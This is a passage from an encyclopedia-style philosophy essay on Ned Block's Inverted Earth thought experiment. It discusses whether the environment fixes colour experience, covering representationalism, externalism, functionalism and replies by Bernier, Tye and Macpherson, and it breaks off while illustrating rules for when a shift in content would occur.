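# The Inverted Earth thought experiment and whether the environment fixes what colour experience is like

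## Experience, content and what the environment might fix

Inverted Earth is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind that the American philosopher Ned Block published in 1990. A traveller with colour-inverting lenses in the eyes goes to an imagined planet where everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart on Earth, and notices no change. Block used the case to argue against functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causal role, and representationalism, which explains what an experience is like by what it represents. The case also raises the more general question of whether a person's surroundings could help to make colour experience what it is, even if everything inside the person stayed the same.

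### Phenomenal character and representational content

Someone who looks in turn at vermilion, crimson and turquoise patches has three experiences, and what it is like to have each one is different. The crimson experience is more like the vermilion one than the turquoise one. Philosophers call what it is like to have an experience its phenomenal character, or, in an older term, its "qualia". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, the source of the patches example, cautions that the phrase "the character of seeing crimson" picks out a feature of the experience without defining it, just as "the last man to walk on the moon" picks out Eugene Cernan without giving the meaning of his name. So one can ask without contradiction whether another person's experience of crimson things might have a different phenomenal character, or whether their experience of something green might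 have that same character.

Hardly anyone denies that experiences have phenomenal character in this sense. As Block observes in his reference article *Qualia*, the controversy begins with whether we can capture it in other terms, such as what a state represents or how it functions in the mind.

The representational content of an experience is how it presents the world as being, for example that the sky is blue. The experience is accurate if the world is that way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000), Ludwig sees a real tomato in good light, and his experience accurately represents something red in front of him. George Edward hallucinates a tomato exactly like it. His experience has the same kind of content but is inaccurate, because nothing red is there. Bertie has a green after-image from a red flash bulb. On the representationalist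 analysis, his experience is also inaccurate, because it represents a green blob at a spot in the room where there is none. Some philosophers, including Charles Travis and Bill Brewer, deny that perception represents anything, so they need another account of the difference between seeing accurately and seeing inaccurately.

### Representationalism and its appeal

Representationalism ties phenomenal character to representational content. In its weak form it holds that content settles character: if two experiences represent the world in the same way, they are alike in what it is like to have them. In its strong form it holds that character is a kind of content. What it is like to see the redness of a tomato would then simply be the property of visually representing red, much as water is H2O. The strong form entails the weak one, but the reverse does not hold, since one thing can settle another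 without being identical to it. (Some authors use "weak representationalism" for the much thinner claim that experiences have content at all.)

On either version, representing red is not enough to make something look red. A person can represent red by writing the French word "rouge" on a blackboard without anything looking red to anyone. Bourget and Mendelovici (2013), in *Tracking representationalism*, make the same point about mental states. Seeing pure red, thinking about it, holding a standing belief about it and registering it unconsciously in early visual processing arguably all represent the same colour, yet only the first has the phenomenal character of seeing red. Representationalists therefore add a condition on how a state represents. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye require, roughly, that the state represent without using concepts and be available to inform thought and belief. William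 Lycan appeals to the functional role of each sense, so that representing a property visually differs in character from representing it by touch. From here on, "same content" means the same content represented in the same way.

Part of the view's appeal comes from introspection. In *The Intrinsic Quality of Experience*, Harman (1990) describes Eloise looking at a tree. All the colours she experiences seem to her to be features of the tree and its surroundings, not of her experience. Harman invites readers to look at a tree and try to find anything else to attend to. Tye adds that content and character seem to vary together. If an experience represented a tomato as having a different colour, for example, what the experience is like would change too. If we can notice nothing in experience except the world as represented, it is natural to conclude that the character of experience consists in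 representing the world that way.

Eloise's case does not establish that conclusion. It supports the claim that vision represents external things, which few philosophers dispute. The argument for representationalism also needs the premises that introspection would reveal any further relevant feature of an experience, and that it never does. Amy Kind and Brian Loar doubt the second premise, holding that people can, with some effort, attend to qualities of the experience itself. Blurred vision is a standard test case. Seeing a sharp-edged object blurrily differs from seeing an object as having blurry edges, and the blur in the first case seems to be a feature of the seeing. Tye replies that the blurred experience represents less, because it places the object's edges only within broad limits. This gives representationalists a way to respond, but they have to find a difference in content for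 each new example.

The other attraction of representationalism is that it might help explain consciousness. When Bertie has a green after-image, nothing in the room is green, and presumably nothing in his brain is either, which raises the question of where the green he experiences is. One traditional answer is that it belongs to a sense datum, a non-physical mental object that really is green. Representationalists answer that the green is the colour of a blob that Bertie's experience represents but that does not exist, much as people can think about Pegasus. Physicalists then have no green object to account for. Bourget and Mendelovici describe how Dretske, Tye and Lycan build on this by first explaining phenomenal character by representational content, and then explaining content by a physical relation of tracking, in which an inner state carries information about a feature of the surroundings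 or otherwise correlates with it. If both steps succeed, consciousness has a place in the physical world. This argument will have little appeal for philosophers who already accept non-physical properties, but it is a strong one for physicalists, which is why it matters so much whether Inverted Earth refutes the first step.

### Content externalism

Content externalism is the view that what a mental state represents depends partly on the subject's surroundings or history. The classic case is Twin Earth, from Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Putnam imagined a planet like Earth except that its lakes and oceans hold a liquid with a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ, which people there call "water" and cannot tell from H2O by taste or in ordinary use. In 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, an Earthling named Oscar and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly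 the same feelings and inner monologue. Yet Oscar's word "water" applied to H2O, while his double's applied to XYZ. Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979) makes a similar argument about the social environment. A patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, which is false, since arthritis affects only joints. Burge then supposes that the patient had the same bodily history in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments outside the joints. There the patient's word does not mean arthritis, so he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, although nothing within him is different. In *Other Bodies*, Burge argued that Putnam's example also concerns people's mental states as well as their words.

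Both cases are about words and thoughts, and both hold experience constant. Putnam supposes that the double has the same sense data, and Burge that the patient has the same pains and visual fields. So neither case shows that the look of a colour depends on anything outside the person. To apply to colour experience, externalism has to be extended from thought to perception. Suppose that on Earth red things reliably cause a certain state of the visual system, and that this connection makes the state represent red. If green things reliably caused the same state in someone elsewhere with an exactly similar brain, the state would represent green in that person. A ripe tomato on Earth and a cucumber elsewhere could then put the two people in matching brain states that represented different colours.

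One can accept externalism about thoughts and resist this extension. There is no consensus even on externalism about thoughts. *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate* (Gertler 2012) cites a 2009 survey in which only a bare majority of philosophers counted themselves externalists. But anyone who takes the second step of the tracking programme will find the extension hard to avoid, because tracking is a relation to things outside the head.

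### What "fixing" experience could mean

Everyone agrees that the environment causes colour experiences. A tomato in good light causes an experience of red, and the experience stops when somebody switches off the lamp. This causal dependence doesn't settle whether the tomato is part of what makes the experience the kind it is. George Edward's hallucination has a different cause from Ludwig's experience, but the two may be exactly alike.

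The environment might also shape the visual system as it develops. Suppose that children who grew up under strongly tinted light developed different connections between eye and brain, and as adults saw tomatoes differently from other people. Whether this happens is an empirical question. If it does, the environment affects experience by changing the nervous system, and two adults with exactly similar nervous systems could still have exactly similar experiences.

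The dispute over Inverted Earth is about a third claim, that the environment is part of what makes an experience the kind of experience it is. Content externalists make a similar claim about representation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* puts it as the view that contents depend "in a constitutive manner" on items in the external world. Being a thousand miles from Paris, a property Putnam mentions, illustrates the idea. One of two perfect duplicates could have this property while the other lacked it, and examining their bodies would not reveal which was which. The property consists in a relation to Paris, not in any effect Paris has on the person. Phenomenal externalists hold that phenomenal character can depend on surroundings in this way, so that colours can look different to internal duplicates because their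 environments or histories differ. Phenomenal internalists hold that internal duplicates must have the same phenomenal character. They can still accept everything science discovers about the causes and development of colour vision.

Both camps state their positions in terms of duplicates, so both assume that a person's inner constitution can be held fixed while the surroundings change greatly. Susan Hurley and Erik Myin have examined that assumption critically. If a different environment always changed the brain, no actual pair of people could be used to test the constitutive claim separately from the developmental one. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle the matter by observation. It is less damaging to the philosophical argument, which only needs such duplicates to be possible in principle.

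### The inconsistent triad

Three claims, each of which has many defenders, now come into conflict:

1. Representational properties depend on surroundings. Internal duplicates can have experiences that represent different colours.
2. Phenomenal character is representational. The character of seeing red is the property of visually representing red.
3. Phenomenal character is intrinsic to the subject. Internal duplicates must share it.

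The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of inversion cases gives a short proof that these claims cannot all be true. By the first claim, there could be two duplicates on different planets, Jones and Twin Jones, each looking at a tomato in a white bowl, such that the tomato looks red to Jones and green to Twin Jones. By the second claim, Jones's experience has the phenomenal character of seeing red and Twin Jones's has that of seeing green. But the third claim rules out duplicates whose experiences differ in phenomenal character.

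This version relies on strong representationalism. The conflict remains under weak representationalism, but proving it takes one more experience. Weak representationalism allows experiences with different contents to have the same character, so Twin Jones might represent green and still have the character that Jones has on seeing red. Now suppose Jones looks at a cucumber whose colour exactly matches the one that Twin Jones's experience represents. Jones's new experience has the same content as Twin Jones's, but it has the ordinary character of seeing green, while Twin Jones's, by the third claim, has the character of seeing red. Weak representationalism rules this out, because it forbids a difference in character without a difference in content.

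Dretske, Tye and Lycan give up the third claim, as does Alva Noë. They accept that colours can look different to internal duplicates, which lets them keep explaining character by content and content by tracking. Their view conflicts with many people's conviction that how things look to someone now depends only on what is going on inside that person now. Tye has acknowledged the strength of this intuition.

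David Chalmers gives up the first claim, at least for the content that matters to phenomenal character. On his account, the content of a colour experience includes a mode of presentation, a way in which the experience picks out a property. Duplicates can share modes of presentation even when their surroundings make their experiences pick out different properties. Sydney Shoemaker, Terence Horgan and others also defend forms of representationalism on which duplicates must agree. This position is consistent with the internalist conviction and keeps character tied to content. But Chalmers also holds that experience represents in a special phenomenal manner that no functional description can capture, so his version does not provide the physical explanation that drew Dretske, Tye and Lycan to representationalism.

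Block gives up the second claim. He allows that experiences represent colours, but holds that they also have qualities of their own, which he calls "mental paint" and which the environment does not determine. Papineau goes further in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, arguing that a sensory experience consists entirely of its intrinsic qualities and that no relation to outside objects or properties is essential to it. Mendelovici (2023) summarises his view in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*: experiences happen to correlate with things in the world, but being conscious does not by itself give them truth conditions. Papineau then has to explain away the impression that Harman described, since to Eloise the green seems to belong to the leaves.

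The proof shows that at least one of the three claims is false, but not which one. Block uses the traveller to try to settle this. If the contents of the traveller's experiences would eventually match those of the local people, but colours would still look to the traveller as they did on Earth, then the second claim is the one to abandon.

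## The Inverted Earth case step by step

### Harman's version

Gilbert Harman invented Inverted Earth to support the kind of view that Block later used it to attack. He presented the example in his paper *Conceptual Role Semantics* (1982), where he argued that concepts get their content from their functional role, the part they play in perception, reasoning and action. He counted relations to things in the world as part of this role, in a passage included in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*. On this view, something is the concept of red partly because it is used in perceiving red objects.

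The role that counts is the one a concept has in its normal context, and Harman thought that this context could change. If an Earthling moves to Twin Earth and stays, her "water" thoughts will eventually be about XYZ. He applied the same reasoning to how colours look. Suppose someone on Earth wears colour-inverting contact lenses for years. At first the sky looks yellow and ripe apples look green. If she adapts perfectly, Harman's functionalism implies that the sky will look blue to her again, because wearing the lenses has become part of her normal context. As a parallel, he cited people who had worn lenses that turn the visual field upside down and said that the world tended to look upright again as they adapted.

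Harman then imagined a planet where objects have the opposite colours and the people speak something that sounds like English. They call their yellow sky "blue", but according to Harman it looks yellow to them. Next he supposed that someone there adapts perfectly to colour-inverting lenses. When this person looks up, the physical basis of the experience is the same as in a normal person looking at the sky on Earth. Harman nevertheless concludes that the sky looks orange to the person wearing the lenses and blue to the person on Earth. "Orange" is the word in the 1982 passage that Bartlett quotes in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, while the text Harman republished in 1999 has "yellow". This is phenomenal externalism, and Harman accepted a strange consequence of it. If a brain in this same state came together by chance in outer space, there would be no non-arbitrary answer to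 whether it was experiencing blue or yellow, because the answer would depend on which context one took as normal.

### What Block changed

Block (1990), in *Inverted Earth*, kept Harman's planet, language and lenses but changed the person who wears the lenses. Harman had compared two people on different planets, neither of whom had seen both skies. Block has one person see Earth's sky first and the other planet's sky later, so we can ask whether anything looks different to her. Harman's lens-wearer also needs time to adapt, since the lenses would at first make a familiar sky look wrong. Block's traveller has nothing to adapt to, because she gets the lenses and the new planet at the same time and the two inversions cancel out.

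Bartlett reports that Block's paper began as a reply to Harman's 1990 defence of functionalism. Block credited Harman with the example but did not mention that Harman had used it to illustrate externalism. Bartlett thinks this omission misled later readers, who treated the case only as a counterexample for externalists to answer. Externalists about thought rely on Twin Earth to make their view plausible, and Bartlett thinks externalists about phenomenal character need Inverted Earth for the same purpose.

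### The parts of the story

On Inverted Earth, the sky is yellow, the grass red and the fire hydrants green. Block insists that things there really have these colours and that a visiting team of scientists would agree, in passages that Speaks (2007) reproduces in *Spectrum inversion as a challenge to intentionalism*. For readers who doubt that such a planet is possible, Block suggests in *Qualia* that they imagine two people who grow up in separate rooms, where everything in one room has the complementary colour of its counterpart in the other.

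The colour words are inverted too. People on Inverted Earth call their yellow sky "blue", and what they say is true because they mean yellow by "blue". Likewise, they mean red by "green". Without this second inversion, the traveller would notice something was wrong as soon as a neighbour mentioned the colour of the sky.

Mad scientists drug the traveller and, while she is unconscious, put lenses in her eyes that make the yellow sky affect her brain exactly as a blue sky would at home. Bartlett explains that without the lenses, the yellow sky would put her brain into a different state, and an internalist could then attribute any change in her experience to that change in her brain. Twin Earth needs no such device because H2O and XYZ look the same. Whether a real lens could do this is a question for colour science.

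The scientists also change her body pigments. Her skin comes from Earth, so its colour would otherwise look wrong through the lenses when she looked at her feet.

They then put her in the place of a counterpart whose life on Inverted Earth matches hers in everything except colour. She wakes up and notices no difference. She looks out of the window and thinks the sky is as blue as ever. Block says this thought is false, because on the first day she still means blue by "blue" and the sky is yellow.

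In the final step, Block supposes that she is kidnapped at fifteen and lives on Inverted Earth for fifty years. By then, he holds, her physical and linguistic surroundings have changed what her mental states represent. When she thinks "the sky is blue" she means that it is yellow, as her neighbours do, and she is right. He also holds that the sky still looks to her as Earth's sky did. Tye has described this last claim as an assumption of the example, but Bartlett points out that it is Block's conclusion. The story includes the claim that nothing looks different on the first morning, but it can be told in full without saying how things look fifty years later.

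In *Mental Paint and Mental Latex* (1996), Block amended the story so that the traveller knows about the move and adopts the local language. This makes the change in what she means easier to accept. An unwitting traveller thinks she is using "blue" as she always has, and it may be unclear why living somewhere else should override that. A traveller who has decided to use colour words as the local people do has a reason to mean yellow by "blue", perhaps long before fifty years are up. The amendment helps less with visual experience, because deciding to call yellow things "blue" does not obviously change the colour that her vision represents the sky as having.

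### A worked example

Block uses arbitrary labels for the brain states involved in seeing colours. On Earth, red things cause X-oscillations, green things Y-oscillations, blue things Z-oscillations and yellow things W-oscillations. The table applies these labels to three objects on each planet. The Earth rows describe the traveller as if she had stayed home without lenses, so they don't change over time. The last column uses colour words as people on Earth use them.

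| Object | Its colour | Brain state (after the lenses, on Inverted Earth) | Content on arrival | Content after fifty years, according to Block | How it looks, according to Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth sky | blue | Z | blue | blue | blue |
| Earth tomato | red | X | red | red | red |
| Earth grass | green | Y | green | green | green |
| Inverted Earth sky | yellow | Z | blue (inaccurate) | yellow (accurate) | blue, like Earth's sky |
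| Inverted Earth tomato | green | X | red (inaccurate) | green (accurate) | red, like an Earth tomato |
| Inverted Earth grass | red | Y | green (inaccurate) | red (accurate) | green, like Earth's grass |

### Same character with different content

The best-known argument from the case compares the two skies:

1. After fifty years, looking at Inverted Earth's sky has the same phenomenal character for the traveller as looking at Earth's sky had before the move.
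2. Her experience of Earth's sky represented it as blue.
3. After fifty years, her experience of Inverted Earth's sky represents it as yellow.
4. So two experiences can have the same phenomenal character and different representational content.

This conclusion contradicts strong representationalism, which identifies the character of seeing blue with visually representing blue. Weak representationalists can accept it because they claim only that content determines character. Speaks therefore describes the case in *Inverted earth* (2009) as, in the first instance, an argument against the converse claim that experiences with the same character have the same content.

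### Same content with different character

To threaten weak representationalism, Block needs two experiences that have the same content but differ in character. The table includes such a pair, the traveller's experiences of the tomato on Earth and the grass on Inverted Earth. To rule out differences in shape and texture, suppose the traveller sees only a small, even patch of each, and both patches are the same shade of red.

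1. Before the move, looking at a red tomato differed in phenomenal character from looking at green grass.
2. After fifty years, looking at Inverted Earth's red grass has the same phenomenal character for the traveller as looking at Earth's green grass had.
3. So looking at Inverted Earth's red grass differs in phenomenal character from looking at the Earth tomato (from 1 and 2).
4. The tomato experience represented red and, after fifty years, the experience of Inverted Earth's grass represents red as well.
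5. The two experiences do not differ in any other content that could explain the difference in character.
6. So two experiences can have the same representational content and different phenomenal character.

If this argument works, content does not determine character, and representationalism fails even in its weak form. The argument also adds little to what the comparison of the skies already required. Its second premise extends to grass the claim that character stays the same, and its fourth extends the claim that content shifts. Someone who accepts both claims for the sky would need a special reason to reject them for grass. Speaks uses blue and yellow instead. He supports the premise that the traveller's later yellow-feeling experiences match her earlier ones by remarking that one could ask her. Her answer is good evidence only if she reliably remembers how things looked on Earth, which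 externalists dispute.

Speaks (2007) draws a more general conclusion. A weak representationalist can allow that some differences in content make no difference to what an experience is like. But on Earth, whether an experience represented blue or yellow greatly affected what it was like. If this makes no difference for the traveller, something other than content must have contributed to the character of her experiences.

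### The contrast with the inverted spectrum

The older argument against functionalism and representationalism uses an inverted spectrum. John Locke imagined in 1689 that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would call violets "blue", tell the flowers apart equally well and never discover the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Locke's two men differ from birth and belong to the same linguistic community. Block calls Inverted Earth "the converse of the inverted spectrum" because it changes the world and, if he is right, leaves the subject's experience as it was, whereas Locke's case changes the perceiver and keeps the world the same.

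Block thinks his case is a better argument than the inverted spectrum because it avoids two difficulties. One arises in comparing two people. Suppose that ripe tomatoes cause X-oscillations in one person's brain and Y-oscillations in another's. A functionalist can deny that tomatoes therefore look different to them. X-oscillations lead the first person to say "red" and to group tomatoes with blood and fire hydrants, and Y-oscillations lead the second to do the same. The functionalist can say that the experience is the larger brain state that includes these tendencies, and that the two people merely realise it differently. Block concedes that this reply leaves the defender of the inverted spectrum "stymied".

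In one version of the story, the traveller has an identical twin who received the lenses at birth and grew up on Inverted Earth with adoptive parents. Each twin looks at the local sky, has Z-oscillations and says "How blue!", and Block can suppose that their brains are alike down to the molecules. Anyone who thinks that the character of experience depends only on the brain must then agree that the skies look the same to them. Block can also argue without that assumption, because the traveller notices no difference after the switch.

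The other difficulty concerns a spectrum inversion within one person's life, which Block describes in four stages. A person with normal colour vision has inverting lenses put in and reports that grass looks red. Over time she adapts until she calls grass "green" without thinking, though she remembers that it used to look the way blood looks now. Finally, she loses this memory to amnesia and functions exactly as she did at the start. Georges Rey objects to the adaptation, Stephen White to the amnesia, and Daniel Dennett to both the initial inversion and the adaptation. Block himself regards the adaptation, which the traveller to Inverted Earth does not go through, as the weakest point, because the way red things look might change while the person's responses to them are changing.

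Block's case, unlike Locke's, requires the premise that the content of the traveller's experiences changes because she lives on another planet. Harman already believed that the normal context determines content, so the argument is especially good against him. It has no force against someone who denies that a change of planet could change what colour experiences represent.

### The argument against functionalism

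Functionalists disagree about how far the causal role that defines an experience extends. A short-arm role stops at the body and includes only stimulation of the sense organs, other mental states and bodily movements. A long-arm role also includes the objects in the world that cause the state and those it leads the person to choose. Block illustrates the difference with Munsell chips, a standard set of colour samples. If each twin has to match a chip to the sky, the one on Earth will pick a blue chip and the one on Inverted Earth will pick a yellow chip from the same set.

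After fifty years, yellow things cause the traveller's Z-oscillations, which guide her to yellow things. Her Z-oscillations therefore have the long-arm role that W-oscillations had on Earth. If long-arm role determined phenomenal character, the sky would now look to her the way yellow things used to look. Block says that it looks the way Earth's sky did, so he concludes that long-arm role does not determine phenomenal character. Harman's functionalism is of this long-arm kind, so he has to reject Block's claim about how the sky looks.

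Other functionalists could appeal only to short-arm roles, which are purely internal. These roles are the same in both twins, so a short-arm functionalist expects the skies to look the same to both, and the case is no objection to this view. Block answers by asking which internal roles could distinguish an experience of red from an experience of green. The natural candidates are a person's beliefs and desires, such as the belief that blood is red. But Block imagines someone who grows up in a room where a computer changes the colour of everything at least every ten seconds. This person would see colours without lasting beliefs about which things have them.

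The example works against a definition in terms of such beliefs, but it leaves other internal roles in place. Even in that room, orange would look more like red than like blue, and the occupant could sort colours by similarity. A short-arm functionalist might define each colour experience by its position in this network of similarities. Block would then need an inverted spectrum after all, to show that the experiences could change while the network stayed the same. Harman did not want to retreat to inner roles, and argued that there is no natural border between inner and outer ones, whether at the skin, the nerve endings or some part of the brain.

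### Bernier's objection

Bernier (2000), in *Fonctionnalisme et similarité phénoménale*, defends functionalism by arguing that Block's two claims about the traveller cannot both be true. He imagines himself as the traveller, falling asleep on a beach in Martinique under a clear blue sky and waking up on Inverted Earth. Long afterwards, he lies on a beach there and looks up. According to Bernier, readers accept that his experience has the same character as before only because they can imagine him truly saying both "The sky looks blue to me" and "The sky looks the same colour to me as it did in the past."

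Bernier asks which language he would be speaking. Block's reason for thinking that the content has changed is that the traveller's colour words now have their local meanings. Bernier sees no difficulty in the phrase "looks the same colour as", because people from the two planets would agree about which pairs of objects match. The trouble comes from "looks blue", which in the local language means what "looks yellow" means in ours. Bernier relies on the principle that if two things look the same colour to someone, then one of them looks blue to that person only if the other does too. The traveller can therefore reason as follows:

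1. The sky here looks blue to me.
2. The sky here looks the same colour to me as Earth's sky did.
3. So Earth's sky looked blue to me.

This conclusion is true in the language of Earth, but in the local language it means that Earth's sky looked yellow, which contradicts the story. Bernier infers that the traveller must still be using "looks blue" in its original sense. If so, Block has given no good reason to think the content of the experience has changed, and the two experiences of the sky have the same content and the same functional role. Bernier concludes that Block's distinction between phenomenal character and representational content is incoherent.

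The objection does expose an ambiguity in how Block tells the story. When he writes that the yellow sky looks blue to the traveller, he is describing what the experience is like. In another sense, something looks blue to a person if her experience represents it as blue, and in that sense Block thinks the sky has stopped looking blue to her. Given this distinction, he can reject Bernier's principle. Two things may look alike in character while the traveller's experiences represent them as having different colours, as Block claims about the two skies. Bernier is therefore assuming that experiences with the same character have the same content, and he needs an independent argument for that. The traveller of the 1996 version could even report the comparison without a colour word, by saying that the sky looks as it did on Earth although she knows that its colour is different.

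Bernier also takes Block to assume that the meaning of a person's colour words determines the content of her colour experiences. Many of Block's opponents, such as causal covariation theorists, don't assume this. They hold that the traveller's visual states would come to represent yellow because yellow things regularly cause them, even if she never spoke to anyone. Block can therefore make both comparisons against these theorists without relying on what the traveller means by "blue".

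## Whether the traveller's experiences come to represent different colours

Block's argument depends on the premise that, after fifty years, the traveller's experience of the yellow sky represents it as yellow. The causal covariation theory seems to imply this premise. On that theory, a state represents whatever it reliably covaries with in the subject's current normal environment, and on Inverted Earth the state that blue things used to cause covaries with yellow things. Whether the theory does imply the premise depends on what counts as the subject's normal environment.

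### The causal covariation formula

Michael Tye stated the theory as a formula in a 1995 book, and Macpherson (2000), in *Representational Theories of Phenomenal Character*, tested it on the traveller. In words, a state S of a creature represents that P just in case, under optimal conditions:

1. S occurs in the creature if and only if P is the case, and
2. S occurs because P is the case.

Let S be the Z-oscillations that blue things cause in people on Earth, and let P be the claim that something blue is in view. The second clause excludes coincidences, such as a brain disorder that happened to produce Z-oscillations exactly when blue things were around. The formula allows for error because it specifies optimal conditions. A white wall under a blue lamp may cause Z-oscillations, but a blue lamp is a poor light for seeing colours, so the oscillations still represent blue and misrepresent the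 wall. In a version from 2000 that Bourget and Mendelovici quote, Tye asks what the state would occur with if conditions were optimal, so the formula applies even to someone whose present conditions are bad.

A theory of this kind also has to explain why a state represents a distant cause rather than a nearer one. Blue objects cause Z-oscillations by way of the light that reaches the retina, and Z-oscillations correlate with that light too. The choice matters on Inverted Earth because the lenses make the light reaching the traveller's retina the same as it was on Earth. If Z-oscillations represented patterns of light on the retina, their content would never change. The premise that content shifts therefore assumes that Z-oscillations represent the colours of objects. Tye and Harman have independent reasons to accept this assumption, since colours seem to people to be features of trees and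 skies.

Tye's formula does not mention how long the traveller has been on Inverted Earth, and yellow things cause her Z-oscillations as reliably on the first morning as fifty years later. If wearing the lenses there were optimal from the start, her experience would represent yellow at once, and she would make no mistake about the sky. If it never became optimal, her experience would always represent blue. To get Block's result, that she is wrong at first and right later, a theorist has to say that what counts as optimal changes while she lives there.

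Tye once accepted a change of this sort, writing in 1998 that experiences change their contents as they come to correlate with different things in a new setting and to produce behaviour that suits those things. This fits a person on Earth who puts in inverting lenses and slowly relearns how to act. It does not explain why the traveller's experiences should take years to change, because she can already pick out the objects her neighbours ask for on her first day and has nothing to relearn. The delay must come from her history on Earth, which is not part of this account.

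### Block's reasons for the shift

Block himself thinks that the traveller's embedding in a new physical and linguistic environment would eventually outweigh her past. He adds an analogy that he credits to the philosopher Martin Davies. Suppose the traveller could recognise Margaret Thatcher before she left Earth, and now sees Thatcher's counterpart on the other planet. At first she thinks "That's Margaret Thatcher" and is mistaken. After enough years, she uses those words to express a true judgement about the counterpart.

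The analogy makes it plausible that a person's capacity to recognise something can come to pick out a different thing without the person noticing. But the traveller's judgement about who the woman is changes, while the visual experience apparently does not. Thatcher and her counterpart have the same face and hair, so the traveller's vision can represent these correctly throughout. Block's argument about colour requires a change in what vision itself represents, and the analogy supports this only if seeing the sky as blue is enough like recognising a person.

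The appeal to language has a similar limit. The traveller defers to her neighbours about how to use "blue", so it is reasonable to say that she comes to mean yellow by it, but visual experience involves no such deference. Macpherson reports two considerations that Block applies to experience itself: the normal cause of the experience is now something yellow, and the experience leads the traveller to believe that something yellow is in front of her. The first consideration repeats the covariation theory. The second assumes that the content of experience follows the content of belief. An opponent can reject this assumption, since people often believe that things are other than they look.

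### Words and beliefs without perception

One could therefore accept that the traveller's words and beliefs change but deny that her colour experiences do. Dretske takes this position because he thinks evolution fixed what colour experiences represent. *On the Asymmetry between Twin Earth and Inverted Earth* denies both changes. According to the paper, a newcomer to Twin Earth can see the local liquid, although she misidentifies it. A newcomer to Inverted Earth cannot see the colours of things because the lenses prevent it, and it is implausible that time alone would change this. The comparison identifies a real difference between the cases, but it persuades only those who already regard the lenses as an obstacle to sight. A covariation theorist may reply that after fifty years the lenses have become part of how she sees.

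Representationalists who hold that only the traveller's words and beliefs change face a problem of their own, which Macpherson (2005) sets out in *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism*. After forty years the traveller says, "The sky looks blue to me." If her words have their local meanings, she is saying that it looks yellow to her. But on this position her experience still represents blue, so according to representationalism it is still like seeing blue. She is therefore wrong about what her present experience is like, and wrong in the same way about every colour she sees. People do make mistakes about their experiences, but Macpherson thinks that error on this scale would invite the strongest forms of scepticism.

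A representationalist might reply that "looks blue" describes the experience indirectly. The traveller may mean only that the sky looks the way things of that colour typically look to her, which is true. Macpherson answers with another case. A woman who grew up on Earth, say, now lives alone in a room where everything cycles quickly through the colours of the rainbow. A succession of lenses compensates exactly, so a ripe tomato always looks red to her. She talks to other English speakers by radio. When she says that the tomato looks red, she seems to be right. But after a long enough stay, red things no longer typically cause that experience, so her report would be false on the indirect reading.

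Macpherson concludes that a representationalist who keeps experience constant must let colour beliefs take their content from experience, and so must give up the externalism of Putnam and Burge. Speaks disagrees that externalism has to go. Putnam and Burge claimed that the content of some thoughts depends on more than what is inside the thinker, and they could allow that thoughts about colour get their content differently from thoughts about water or arthritis. This seems correct, and it gives representationalists a consistent position. It implies that after fifty years the traveller still means blue by "blue" and has been wrong about the sky all that time. That is easier to accept for the unwitting fifteen-year-old than for the traveller in Block's 1996 version, who has deliberately adopted the local vocabulary.

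### The lenses as part of the perceiver

By the time of Macpherson's 2005 paper, Tye had come to prefer the view that the content of the traveller's experiences never changes. He argued that the formula should ignore conditions in which a person wears inverting lenses, because the scientists who put them in have "tampered with his visual transducers" and nobody has restored them. If the traveller took out the lenses, blue things would cause her Z-oscillations again, so those oscillations still represent blue, however long she stays. The theory that seemed to support Block's premise can therefore also be used to deny it, depending on whether the lenses are part of her visual system or interfere with it.

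Tye counts the lenses as an interference because they alter the natural state of the traveller's eyes, even though she can still tell apart all the colours she could before. He applies this reasoning even to an imaginary creature that comes into existence by chance, with no evolutionary past. On his view, its visual states get their first contents in the surroundings where it begins to thrive, and lenses inserted later distort its colour vision just as they distort the traveller's.

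Other versions of the story make the boundary harder to draw. Block sometimes replaces the lenses with surgery that crosses the wires between the eyes and the rest of the brain, so there is no device to remove. The twin who received the lenses at birth is also a hard case, because her Z-oscillations have gone with yellow things for as long as she has been able to see. If the lenses still count as tampering, she has misperceived almost every colour in her life. If they do not, the same device interferes with one twin's visual system but is part of the other's. The second answer is more plausible for someone who thinks that content depends on an individual's surroundings, but it makes the status of the lenses depend on when they were inserted.

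A tracking theorist cannot escape the difficulty by defining optimal conditions as those in which people see colours correctly. Byrne (2002), in *Tye on Color and the Explanatory Gap*, discusses a related demand from the philosopher C. L. Hardin that anyone who thinks objects have real colours specify which viewing conditions reveal them. Byrne notes the unhelpful answer that when a tomato looks red, the conditions are good just in case it is red. Someone who merely believes in colours may have to accept this answer. In Tye's formula it would be circular, because the formula is supposed to explain what an experience represents, and whether the experience is correct depends on what it represents.

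### Which environment is normal

Even if the lenses count as part of the traveller, the theorist still has to say which surroundings matter. Macpherson's thesis describes Morag, a philosophy student who works as a courier for tourists and spends a few days on each planet in turn. She wears inverting lenses only on Inverted Earth, and puts them on and takes them off in a spacecraft decorated in grey.

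If each planet provides its own optimal conditions, Morag's experience of the sky represents blue on one and yellow on the other, so what it represents changes with every trip. Her experiences then have definite contents, but we have to give up the idea that a shift takes years. If her normal environment includes both planets, Z-oscillations occur with blue things half the time and yellow things the other half. They then track neither colour, and the formula gives no reason to say that they represent either. It would be strange if someone who could easily sort objects by colour on both planets did not visually represent colours at all.

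Tye's preferred answer avoids this problem, since Morag's lenses never count and Z-oscillations always represent blue. It handles the woman in the colour-changing room in the same way. These cases give covariation theorists a reason, apart from Inverted Earth, to hold that content stays the same when the surroundings change. But if they accept this, they no longer support the premise Block needs.

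### How long a shift would take

If content does shift, and the shift depends on the balance between past and present causes, the theory needs a rule for weighing those causes. Two simple rules, which are illustrations rather than proposals from the literature, give very different dates for the shift in a traveller who is kidnapped at fifteen and sees the sky equally often in every year of her life.

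Under a lifetime-majority rule, Z-oscillations represent whichever colour has caused them for more of her life. Blue caused them for her first fifteen years, so their content changes when she is thirty.

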